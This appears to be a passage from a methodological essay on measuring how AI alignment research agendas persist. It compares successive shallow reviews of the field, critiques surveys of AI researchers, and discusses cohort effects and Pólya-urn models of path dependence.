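Under the strict rule, an agenda survives only if a live entry has the same name, ignoring spelling and the names of organisations. Under the loose rule, it survives if a live entry addresses the same problem or if the same people are doing related work. The strict rule is easy to apply, but an agenda that has only been renamed counts as dead. The loose rule takes more judgement, and a generous coder can find a successor for almost any agenda.

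The denominator should always be the number of entries in the earlier review. If two agendas merge, both count as survivors under the loose rule, even though the later review has one fewer entry. If one agenda splits into three, it still counts as one survivor.

### Fifteen entries from the 2023 edition

The next table tracks 15 entries from 2023 to 2025. The sample is not random and includes several disputed cases and some simple ones, so its rates illustrate the method and are not estimates for the whole edition. No second coder has checked the coding. "No live entry" means that the reviewers do not list the agenda as active, for whatever reason.

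| Entry in 2023 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Code by 2025 | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation engineering (altering a model's internal states to steer its output) | Same name | Same name | Continued | Yes | Yes |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn similar concepts) | Same name | Same name | Continued | Yes | Yes |
| The Learning-Theoretic Agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | Same name | Same name | Continued | Yes | Yes |
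| Mild optimisation (AI that settles for "good enough") | Same name | Same name | Continued | Yes | Yes |
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment | Iterative alignment | Renamed | No | Yes |
| Social-instinct AGI (learning from the brain circuits behind social instincts) | Omitted, then restored | Brainlike-AGI Safety | Renamed | No | Yes |
| DeepMind's scalable alignment work | Same name | Debate | Renamed | No | Yes |
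| Externalised reasoning oversight (supervising a model through its written reasoning) | Listed as having no public output | Chain of thought monitoring | Renamed | No | Yes |
| Open Agency Architecture (planning with a world model that humans can check) | Guaranteed safe AI | Guaranteed-Safe AI | Merged | No | Yes |
| Provably safe systems (requiring proofs that an AI's actions are safe) | Guaranteed safe AI | Guaranteed-Safe AI | Merged | No | Yes |
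| OpenAI's Superalignment (building an automated alignment researcher) | Automated alignment research; weak-to-strong generalization | Weak-to-strong generalization; using models to align other models | Split | No | Yes |
| Shard theory (explaining behaviour by many competing internal influences) | "(Descendents of) shard theory" | No live entry; two of its researchers appear elsewhere | Split | No | Yes, on people only |
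| Interactions between language models | Inactive | Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Merged | No | Yes |
| Cyborgism (humans and language models doing alignment research together) | Same name | No live entry | Unlisted or inactive | No | No |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (an AI that works out its own goal from a mathematical definition) | Same name | No live entry | Unlisted or inactive | No | No |

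Four of the 15 agendas (27%) survive under the strict rule, and 13 (87%) survive under the loose one. This gap matters much more than the exact value of either rate, because the same field appears to replace most of its agendas within two years under the strict rule and to keep nearly all of them under the loose one. A single survival rate for alignment agendas is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

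Most of the gap comes from renamed agendas. The compiler of the 2023 edition preferred "blind output alignment" to "prosaic alignment" but kept the established name. The 2024 reviewers replaced it. They also noted that Christiano's original post was about aligning "prosaic AGI", so the usual phrase already differed from the original.

Social-instinct AGI, which is mostly the work of Steven Byrnes, is an even clearer case. Thomas and Eli called it "Brain-like-AGI Safety" in 2022, and it became "social-instinct AGI" in 2023. It was missing from the 2024 edition at first, but the reviewers restored it after Byrnes commented that they had left him out. In 2025 Arb Research listed it as "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Under the strict rule, the agenda counts as surviving from 2022 to 2025 but not from 2023 to 2025. Byrnes's comment alone raises the strict one-year survival rate from seven of the 15 entries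 (47%) to eight (53%).

In 2023, Superalignment was an OpenAI team of perhaps 30 people with a promised fifth of the company's secured computing power. The 2024 reviewers listed the team's name as inactive but kept automated alignment research as an active agenda. One commenter objected that the team and its leaders had gone. A reviewer replied that related work continued at OpenAI and elsewhere, and the commenter agreed that the agenda was still active. In 2025, Arb Research found "no named successor" at OpenAI, but it listed four outputs on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and 12 on using existing models to align others.

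Shard theory is the weakest "yes" in the table. The 2024 reviewers said it was by then "more of an empirical ML agenda". The 2025 review lists two of its researchers, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, under inoculation prompting, the practice of prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more widely. They may still be testing ideas from shard theory, but the descriptions of the two agendas have little in common. If a coder rejects this match, the loose rate falls to 80%.

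The reviewers' labels can also make an agenda look more united than it is. The 2023 compiler hoped that provably safe systems would merge with the Open Agency Architecture, and a year later both were under "Guaranteed safe AI". But the 2024 reviewers called this "a multi-team agenda with some big differences", so they may have grouped together work that remained largely separate. They also named Yoshua Bengio among its people and mentioned his "AI Scientist" proposal as related work, but in 2025 "Scientist AI" had its own entry.

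Similar wording in two reviews suggests that entries match, but it should not count as independent evidence that work continued. The three conditions for safe AI listed for DeepMind's scalable alignment work in 2023 reappear almost word for word under "Debate" in 2025. This shows that the reviewers thought the two entries belonged together, or at least that they reused their own text. The papers listed under each entry would be better evidence of continued work. A name that appears in both reviews needs the same check, since different people may have taken it over. For example, the 2023 edition names nobody under mild optimisation, while the 2024 edition names three people.

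An agenda can also return after appearing to stop. According to Thomas and Eli, externalised reasoning oversight was roughly one person's summer project in 2022. The 2024 reviewers found no public output from it that year, but the 2025 edition lists 17 outputs on monitoring models' written reasoning. The problem and basic method closely match those of the earlier project. However, OpenAI released a model in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering, so later researchers could easily have had the same idea without knowing about that project. A crosswalk can show that work on the problem resumed, but not whether the later work grew out of the earlier work.

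MIRI is not in the table because the 2023 edition's main list has no entry for it. A coder who started from the 2022 overview would have to separate the organisation from its agenda. The 2024 reviewers listed MIRI's agent foundations work as inactive, but the 2025 edition has ten outputs under "Agent foundations", with no organisation in the heading, so the agenda survives under the loose rule.

The 2025 edition also has a separate entry, with four outputs, for "tiling agents", the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. MIRI researchers were already using that name in 2013. The topic had no heading in the 2023 or 2024 edition, so someone comparing only Arb Research's reviews would count one of the field's older technical problems as new in 2025.

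### How omissions lower the survival rate

Suppose that 100 agendas are active when a first review appears, and that it lists them all. By the time of a second review, 95 are still active, but the reviewers find only 80% of live agendas. They list 76 of the original 100. The apparent survival rate is therefore

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or 76%.

Of the 24 agendas that seem to have disappeared, only five have ended. The other 19 are still active, but the second review does not list them. Counting every unlisted agenda as ended would overestimate the number that ended almost fivefold.

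If the reviewers' coverage is known to be 80%, dividing the apparent rate of 76% by 80% gives the true rate of 95%. This assumes that live agendas from the first review are as likely to be listed as other live agendas, and that the reviewers never list a dead agenda as live.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the crosswalk. A coder can only match agendas that the later review lists, so on average apparent survival cannot be higher than coverage. The loose rate of 87% therefore suggests that the 2025 edition covered more than 80% of those of these 15 agendas that were still active, unless chance or generous matching raised the rate. If cyborgism and question-answer counterfactual intervals are both still active but unlisted, the true loose rate is 100%. The coder would have to contact the people involved to find out whether they are still active.

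One way to estimate a review's coverage is to compare it with an independently compiled list, such as a funder's list of current grants. If that list has 50 active agendas and the review includes 40 of them, its coverage is about 80%. The estimate will be too high if both lists tend to miss the same obscure projects, which is likely.

Omissions probably affect small agendas most. The reviewers overlooked Byrnes, but could hardly have overlooked the safety teams of large AI companies. The 2024 reviewers also acknowledged that their method excludes exploratory work without a manifesto and that they probably missed academic research that is hard to find. Individuals or small groups do much of the theoretical work descended from MIRI's early agenda, so omissions could make the field's oldest agendas seem to die out faster than they do.

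All three editions deliberately leave out most work on policy, so an agenda that moved from technical research into governance would disappear from the list even if work on it continued. *Methodology* says that the absence of a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance", and the same caution should apply to a missing agenda.

The 2024 and 2025 editions reduce the problem by listing separately the agendas that the reviewers know to be inactive and those without public output that year. An agenda on the second list might be dormant, secret or between papers, so a coder should not count it as dead without asking the people involved. The reviewers did ask them about most of the agendas moved to these lists in 2025, in case the review had missed something, which makes the lists better evidence than a simple absence.

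Errors in a review's list of outputs could also make a dead agenda appear live. A researcher who commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) reported that three outputs in one entry had correct links but invented titles, and that a critique listed there did not seem to exist. The commenter blamed a language model. This team was active and supplied a corrected list, but a coder who uses outputs as evidence of activity should open the links.

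If reviewers list a fraction f of dead agendas as live, apparent survival becomes

a = s × c + (1 − s) × f,

where s is true survival and c is coverage. With s = 95%, c = 80% and f = 20%, the apparent rate is 77%, so false entries add only one percentage point. If true survival were 50%, they would add ten points. False entries therefore matter most over long periods, when many of the original agendas have ended.

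### Changes in the reviews themselves

The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. The reviewers attribute the increase to searching harder and to the field's growth, which they put at around 20% a year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time technical researchers rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or roughly 26% a year.

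At these rates, 200 links would have grown to between 290 and 320 over two years. Most of the rise to 800 must therefore have come from the wider search, unless the average researcher was also producing far more. The number of links is a poor measure of the field's growth, and an agenda with more links in 2025 than in 2023 may not have grown.

A wider search also makes old agendas look new. Suppose that the same 100 agendas are active in both of two review years, and that reviewers find 50 the first time and 80 the second. If they miss agendas at random, about 40 of the 80 agendas in the second review were missing from the first, so half of the second list would look new even though no agenda had started between the reviews. To avoid this error, an investigator should date each apparently new agenda from its earliest output.

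The headings also changed. The 2023 edition divided most research into understanding models, controlling them, using AI to solve the alignment problem, and theory. In 2025, Arb Research replaced the division between control and understanding with one between "black-box" safety (work on a model's behaviour) and "white-box" safety (work on its internals). Activation engineering moved from the control category in 2024 to white-box safety in 2025. A comparison of the main categories' sizes would count this as a loss for control and a gain for interpretability, though the agenda had only been reclassified.

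Arb Research also based the entries less on prominent people and more on the type of solution, which could explain why DeepMind's scalable alignment work became "Debate". Such a change lowers survival under the strict rule, especially for agendas named after a team. It should have less effect under the loose rule if the later entry still names enough people to match.

Reviewers also changed how finely they divided the field. Evaluations had three entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, when they became a top-level category with separate entries for scheming, deliberate underperformance, self-replication and other risks. Some of the increase reflects new research, but tests for several of these behaviours already existed and had been included in a broader entry. Anyone counting entries would conclude that evaluations had quadrupled in a year and that every agenda left undivided had become a smaller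 share of the field.

Staff estimates are also hard to compare. The 2024 reviewers estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment, while Arb Research's estimate for 2025 was more than 500 "in some sense". Both figures are lower bounds for a loosely defined group that includes the teams training commercial models, so they are not evidence that the workforce halved.

The reviewers say their classification "is specific to this year" and will need changing. They wanted it to describe current research well, and that goal conflicts with comparing research over time. The investigator should therefore reclassify the entries of every edition under one fixed set of definitions, keeping the reviewers' original labels in a separate column. *Methodology* reports that Arb Research tried using software to update the headings to fit the new papers and found the results poor, so people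 would probably still have to do most of the reclassification.

### The claim that agendas "changed completely"

The lead compiler wrote in his introduction to the 2023 edition that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. In a footnote, he made an exception for very broad subjects such as "ontology identification", the problem of how an AI's concepts correspond to human ones. He wondered whether the same would happen by 2028, and guessed that this time a couple of agendas would still be around.

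The crosswalk does not cover the period he was describing, which ran from about 2018 to 2023. It does show how much such a claim depends on the definition of an agenda. If survival continued at the two-year rates in the table, then after five years the strict rate would be

0.267^(5/2) ≈ 4%,

and the loose rate would be

0.867^(5/2) ≈ 70%.

The 2023 edition has about 50 agendas, excluding general entries for laboratories. At the strict rate, two would still have the same name in 2028, which happens to match the compiler's guess. At the loose rate, about 35 would have a recognisable successor. These figures are only illustrative, because the 15 entries are not a random sample and an agenda that has already lasted several years may be less likely to end than a new one. Even if every name changed, the underlying problems could remain largely the same.

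"Completely" was probably too strong for 2018 to 2023, even as a statement about names. Vanessa Kosoy published the Learning-Theoretic Agenda in 2018, and it was still active under that name in 2023 and 2025. According to the 2023 edition, researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016, were "still looking at reward learning". But that edition's theory section begins by saying that theory "used to be all we could do". A large change in the balance of research, with a few old agendas surviving, would fit these details better than total replacement.

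Matching the agendas in Larks's 2018 review to those in the 2023 edition would test the remark directly. The investigator would have to extract agendas from a review organised partly around charities and look for researchers who had moved to other institutions. The 2018 list should include agendas that seemed minor at the time, not only those people still remember.

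## Surveying researchers about where their agendas came from

A crosswalk can show that an agenda lasted, but to learn why people chose it, an investigator has to ask them. A survey can pick up influences that people never had reason to cite, such as a book that persuaded someone to enter the field. Researchers may also admit doubts about their agenda that they keep out of their papers, and say what they would work on if jobs and grants did not limit their choice. If most people working on an agenda would rather work on something else, it probably persists because of its funders or employers.

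None of the four existing surveys described below appears to have asked respondents where their agendas came from, and only one, the AI Impacts series, has repeated its questions over several years.

### Four existing surveys

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* explains that it recruited virtually all of them through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. Respondents rated the research directions listed in the 2023 shallow review. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theoretical work.

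This looks unfavourable for MIRI's 2014 agenda, but AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is more tangible and prestigious in the short term. If so, some might choose differently under other incentives. AE Studio also has a stake in the question, since it pursues "neglected approaches", most of which it expects would count as theory.

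The survey comes closest to measuring private doubt. Respondents generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They may still have been confident in their own work, because someone can think the field is failing and that their agenda is the exception.

AE Studio asked respondents for their own views on various claims and then what they thought the community believed. Respondents accurately guessed which research directions others found promising, but they wrongly expected their colleagues to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years and to see safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible. It would be useful to ask a similar pair of questions about an early framing. If researchers privately reject a framing but think everyone else accepts it, they may keep using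 its terms in papers, and a topic model would overstate its support.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a different population, emailing 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and receiving 111 responses. He asked respondents how well they knew several safety concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. This concept is close to the argument of Omohundro's 2008 paper, which Field cites.

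According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew it "well" or "a fair amount", and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% or so must have known a little. Most respondents were therefore unfamiliar with the concept, but more had heard of it than the abstract suggests.

Field's results are weak evidence about safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship programme. He reports their average agreement with nine statements, and all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people.

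For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate individual research areas, which preserves disagreements that a consensus document like the Singapore report can hide. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 areas. Respondents gave their agreement, on a five-point scale, with two statements about each area they chose:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion.
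- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Scoring importance and tractability separately helps show where practical limits affect the choice of agenda. Eight areas scored highly on importance but not on tractability at the scale of a two-year grant. One was eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano was working on in 2022. A researcher could therefore think that problem important and still work on something that a two-year grant is more likely to advance.

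A few different answers could change the exact ranking. Respondents made 546 assessments, or about five for each area, and four of the top five areas had no more than four raters. The top area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance from three raters and 4.25 for tractability from four. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied these to get a "promise" score of 21.25. If one of the three importance raters had answered 3 instead of 5, the product would have been 18.4, and the area would have dropped from first place to fifth or lower.

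The survey mainly invited researchers whose papers it used as examples of each area, so many respondents may have been rating their own field. The ranking excluded areas with two or fewer ratings on either question, so a small theoretical agenda could be missing even if its few members thought highly of it.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave. The paper came out in September 2026, but the fieldwork took place in December 2024, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

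| Survey | Who received it | Respondents | Asks where an agenda came from? | Repeats questions over several years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, 2024 | Readers of two forums | About 125 | No | No |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | No | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly authors of example papers | 53 | No | No |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 | No | Yes |

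A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions a smaller survey, of 70 people, about arguments for AI risk, and sums it up as "what converted you". This is closer to asking where an agenda came from. But being persuaded that AI is dangerous is different from choosing an agenda, since the same argument could lead one person to interpretability and another to policy.

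The AI Impacts series does track opinion on one early idea, the intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at 41–60%. The median 2023 respondent had worked in their area for five years, so at least half had started there after the 2016 wave. New entrants must have given much the same range of answers as the people before them. However, 41–60% is the middle option, and people without a settled view may choose it, so the stable median could reflect lasting uncertainty as much as interest in the idea.

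### How a questionnaire carries a framing forward

AI Impacts also asks about the alignment problem. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the 2023 survey, 41% said the problem he describes is very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field.

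Just over half of the AI researchers surveyed agreed with Russell's early framing of alignment, but the questionnaire supplied that framing, and many may never have thought of the problem in those terms before. Respondents also did not generally consider alignment more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The sample came from general AI venues, so most of those who agreed with Russell probably worked on other problems.

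Even "important" can mean different things to different respondents. In *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a discussion of the result, one participant quoted the maxim that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack". A respondent who follows this maxim might rate alignment low because they see no way to make progress, while one who considers only the consequences would rate it high.

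In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. These figures add up to 114%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with the claim despite knowing little or nothing about the concept. They might have reached that opinion through films, news reports or their own reasoning, so their agreement is not evidence that Omohundro influenced them.

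Field also assigned respondents at random to one of four short readings, one of them an excerpt from Russell, and found no significant change in their views. This part was completed by 87 people, about 22 per reading, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The result gives no evidence that reading an argument quickly changes people's minds. A more likely problem is that respondents have to express their existing opinions in the questionnaire's terms.

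Questionnaires can also reuse terms from earlier ones. The AI Impacts question about when machines will outperform people uses the phrase "high-level machine intelligence", which Müller and Bostrom (2016) had already used in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The phrase is therefore linked to Bostrom, who also wrote *Superintelligence*. Keeping a term makes successive surveys comparable, but its presence in the results shows only that questionnaire writers still use it.

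The wording of a question can change the answers dramatically. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when every *occupation* could be automated. The questions appear to describe nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098 for the 2024 wave. Some other changes in wording make no detectable difference. When Grace and colleagues added work on bias to their examples of safety research, about the same share of respondents wanted society to prioritize such research more.

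The choice between a supplied list and an open question also affects the answers. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts wave, 46% said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The surveys had different samples, and both results could be accurate, because many researchers will accept that a risk is serious when someone describes it to them, but few mention it unprompted.

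A study of how long research agendas persist should begin with an open question, such as "What problem is your current work trying to solve?" Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that open questions show what comes to mind first and keep people from selecting a risk they had never considered. It found the method too slow and costly for a large survey of the public, but a few hundred replies from alignment researchers would be manageable.

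Later in the survey, respondents can read a framing of the problem assigned at random. Half might read Russell's argument, and the other half a description of the same problem based on failures of current language models. If 54% call the problem important after reading the first version and 53% after reading the second, the 2014 wording is not why they agree. All respondents should then say whether their own work addresses the problem, and name a paper or project that does.

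### Who answers

A well-written question can still give a misleading result if the wrong mix of people answers it. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom use the Alignment Forum. Among the forum users, 70% endorse an early framing, compared with only 20% of the other researchers. An investigator advertises a survey on the forum and gets replies from 150 forum users and 50 others.

| Group | Researchers | Researchers who endorse | Respondents | Respondents who endorse | Weight per respondent | Weighted number who endorse |
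|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 200 | 140 | 150 | 105 | 200 ÷ 150 = 1.33 | 140 |
| Others | 800 | 160 | 50 | 10 | 800 ÷ 50 = 16 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 200 | 115 (57.5%) | | 300 (30%) |

The raw result is 57.5%, almost twice the true figure, although everyone answered honestly. Weighting each respondent by the number of people they represent corrects this, giving 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

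After the correction, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with about six for a simple random sample of 200, because most of the weighted result depends on the 50 people outside the forum. If the investigator can choose whom to contact, it is better to seek more replies from people outside the forum than to rely on heavy weights afterwards.

Weighting also requires knowing how large each group is. If forum users actually made up 40% of the field, the true figure would be 40%, and weights based on 20% would give the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for alignment, because the number of researchers outside the forum depends on how the field is defined.

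Weighting also cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample or whose respondents are unusual. AE Studio recruited almost entirely through forums, so its sample has too few people from elsewhere to represent that group. The organisations its respondents chose to name do not include MIRI or Google DeepMind. If the 50 non-users in the example had replied because they already liked the framing, and 30% of them had endorsed it instead of 20%, the weighted figure would be 38%.

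AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain venues, which avoids dependence on forums, but those who reply may still differ from those who don't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, speculated that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that they over-represent optimists about the field's potential. In the journal version of the 2023 AI Impacts study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but opinions could still have affected who replied within each group.

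Changes in the sample can also create a false trend. If a second survey of the same 1,000 researchers reached 50 forum users and 150 others, the raw share endorsing the framing would be 32.5%. Support would appear to have fallen by 25 percentage points, although nobody had changed their mind.

Two changes in who is sampled could create apparent trends in the AI Impacts surveys. The series expanded from two venues to six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented in the 2024 wave, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues. If these researchers hold distinctive views about early framings, the field's views could appear to change as they gradually drop out of the sample.

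### A questionnaire about origins

An investigator could draw the sample at random from the authors in both the narrow and the broad corpus, and from people named in agenda reviews and on the staff lists of companies and training programmes. The list should include people who have left the field. Those who remain in an agenda are likely to think well of it, so a survey limited to them would miss many of the reasons agendas end.

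The following questions would cover what the existing surveys leave out. The open question about current work should come first, so that later questions cannot influence its answer.

| Question | What the answer can show | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What problem is your current work trying to solve? | Whether respondents use an early framing unprompted | Two people should code the answers independently |
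| What was the first text, talk or course on alignment that you remember? When did you encounter it, and how much of it did you read? | Influence that citations miss | Famous texts are easier to remember |
| Why did you choose your current agenda? | The role of the problem, an adviser, a job, funding or existing skills | People may prefer intellectual reasons to practical ones |
| When did you last change agenda, what did you leave, and why? | Whether agendas last because the same people stay | Respondents may disagree about what counts as a change |
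| If you had five years of funding for any work, what would you do? | How far jobs and grants hold people in place | The answer costs nothing, so it may be optimistic |
| How likely is your agenda to achieve its aim? What would your colleagues say about theirs? | Private doubts, and mistaken beliefs about the views of others | Respondents need to trust that their answers are confidential |
| In what year did you start working on alignment? | The respondent's cohort | Study, part-time work and full-time work need separate dates |

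After the open question about reasons, respondents could divide 100 points among a list of possible reasons. If people who work on RLHF gave an average of 50 points to their employer's needs, 30 to their existing skills and 5 to the 2017 paper on human preferences, that would be evidence against a direct founder effect on their choice of work. The paper might still have influenced them indirectly if it was the reason their employer needed RLHF.

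Confidentiality matters most for the question about doubts. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving genuine probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, for fear of making themselves or the community seem "a bit weird". The commenter, who believed the survey was anonymous, gave them anyway. Others might not, especially if their employer or funder ran the survey. An independent organisation should collect the replies and avoid publishing results for very small groups, since a theorist in a team of three would be easy to identify.

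### Cohorts and repeated waves

A cohort is a group of researchers who entered the field in the same period. Suppose that in 2026 an early framing has the support of 60% of researchers who entered in 2014, 40% of those who entered in 2018 and 20% of those who entered in 2022. This looks like a founder effect that is fading as new people arrive, but there are other explanations:

- **Cohort effect:** people keep the views that were common when they entered.
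- **Age effect:** people's views change as they gain experience. "Age" here means years in the field.
- **Period effect:** an event changes everyone's views at about the same time, as the release of ChatGPT might have done.

A single survey wave cannot separate the effects of entry date, experience and period. In 2026, everyone who entered in 2014 has 12 years of experience and everyone who entered in 2022 has four, so an effect of entry date looks the same as an effect of experience. A period effect cannot be detected because everyone answered in the same year.

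A second wave in 2030 would help. The table shows what to expect if only one of the first two effects is at work:

| Year of entry | Support in 2026 | Support in 2030, cohort effect only | Support in 2030, age effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 2018 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 2022 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

An event that reduced support by ten points in every cohort would subtract ten from each of the 2030 figures.

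Even repeated waves cannot fully separate cohort, experience and period effects, because the survey year always equals the year of entry plus the years of experience. If support rose by five points with each year of experience while opinion across the whole field fell by five points a year, the two changes would cancel and each cohort's figure would stay the same, just as in the column for a pure cohort effect. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as respondents' own accounts of when and why their views changed. Sudden shifts are easier to interpret than steady ones. If all cohorts shifted together in 2023, for instance, a period effect would be the natural explanation.

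Surveying the same people each time also helps distinguish changes of mind from departures. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers endorse a framing. If 30 of the other 60 leave the field, support among those who remain rises from 40% to 57%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey that drew new people from the field each time would record growing support, while one that followed the original 100, including those who left, would show that their views had stayed the same.

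Existing data are of little use for comparing cohorts. Only about 40% of AE Studio's sample, roughly 50 people, had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Very few of them would have entered in the period before 2017, when most of the candidate founding texts appeared. AI Impacts has repeated its survey, but its respondents come from AI research in general, and the published results compare whole samples instead of following cohorts from one wave to the next.

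### Memory and origin stories

Asking people how they entered the field relies on memories that may be ten or fifteen years old. People tend to remember what later seemed significant. Someone who became interested through a conversation with a friend in 2013, and read *Superintelligence* a year later, might now name the book because it is famous and makes a better story. People also misremember dates, and may merge smaller events into the turning point that followed them. These errors would usually favour the founding texts, because famous works are easier to recall than obscure blog posts.

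Asking the same people the origin question twice directly tests their recall, since the true answer cannot change. Suppose 30 of 100 newcomers name *Superintelligence* as their first text in 2026, and 45 of the same 100 name it in 2031. At least 15 people must have given a wrong answer in at least one of the two waves. The earlier answers are more likely to be right, so it is best to ask people soon after they enter the field.

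Older records can help with researchers who entered the field long ago. Applications to training programmes often include a statement of why the applicant is interested, and a forum account shows when someone started posting and what they discussed. An investigator could ask a sample of respondents for permission to compare their answers with these records. Suppose 40 people name a founding text as their first influence, but only 24 of them mentioned it in records from the time. The other 16 accounts may still be accurate, because an applicant may have had no reason to mention the text. The investigator should report both figures and treat the 24 as firmer evidence of early influence.

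## Testing whether an early start caused an agenda to last

Old records can show that a founding text reached people early, but not what those people would have worked on without it, which is what a claim of path dependence is about.

### Why one history is not enough

The standard model of lock-in is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats the process many times. Red balls could stand for papers on an early agenda and blue balls for papers on a rival agenda. Each new researcher would then join the agenda of whichever paper they come across.

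After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of two blues is also one third, and so is the chance of one of each. More generally, after n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has a probability of 1/(n + 1). The red share moves less and less as the urn fills and eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Suppose instead that each researcher has a fixed 70% chance of choosing red, because 70% of the people who compare the two problems think the red one matters more. The share settles again, but at 70% in every history. Someone who sees only one field settle at 70% cannot tell whether the agenda's share is due to early luck or to the appeal of its problem.

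Even a complete record of the draws would not help. If the observer does not know the fixed chance, and considers every value equally likely beforehand, both processes give the same probability to any particular sequence of r reds and b blues:

r! × b! ÷ (r + b + 1)!

For seven reds and three blues in a given order, that is 1 in 1,320 under either process.

A second history would help distinguish the urn from a fixed chance. With a fixed chance, it would also end at 70%, whereas the urn would end within five points of 70% only one time in ten. Early differences that arose by chance would also help distinguish the two. Across many urns, the final red share averages two thirds after a red first draw and one third after a blue one. With a fixed chance, the first draw has no effect on the final share.

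The words "by chance" are essential. Urns with a red 50th draw also end with an average red share of two thirds, but mainly because a red 50th draw is more likely when the urn already holds many red balls. Changing that draw from blue to red would raise the expected final share by only 1/52, or about two percentage points, compared with 33 points for the first draw. Likewise, a grant or a book that arrives midway through an agenda's history may appear to have caused a success that was already under way.

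This urn meets only the weaker of Page's two definitions, since red then blue leaves the same four balls as blue then red.

### Designs for a field with one history

Alignment research has only one history, so an investigator has to look for groups or events that partly stand in for a second one.

| Design | Comparison group | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities with little contact with the founding texts | Researchers on similar systems who knew the texts | Reference lists, forum activity and interviews from both communities | Some contact is likely, and the communities differ in other ways |
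| Independent rediscovery of a problem | Problems from the same text that outsiders did not raise | A search for each problem among authors with no citation path to the text | Ideas also spread by word of mouth |
| Loss of a leader, funder or team | Similar agendas without such a loss | Output, authors and funding for several years before and after | Few events, often with causes connected to the research |
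| Arrival of large language models | Newer agendas that suit the models equally well or badly | Yearly output, and ratings of each agenda's fit | The models affected the whole field at once |
| Random assignment of first readings | Newcomers who start with a different text | Consent, and several years of follow-up | Shows effects on individuals, not on the field |

None of the alignment studies described so far ran any of these tests, although some of them collected data that would be useful.

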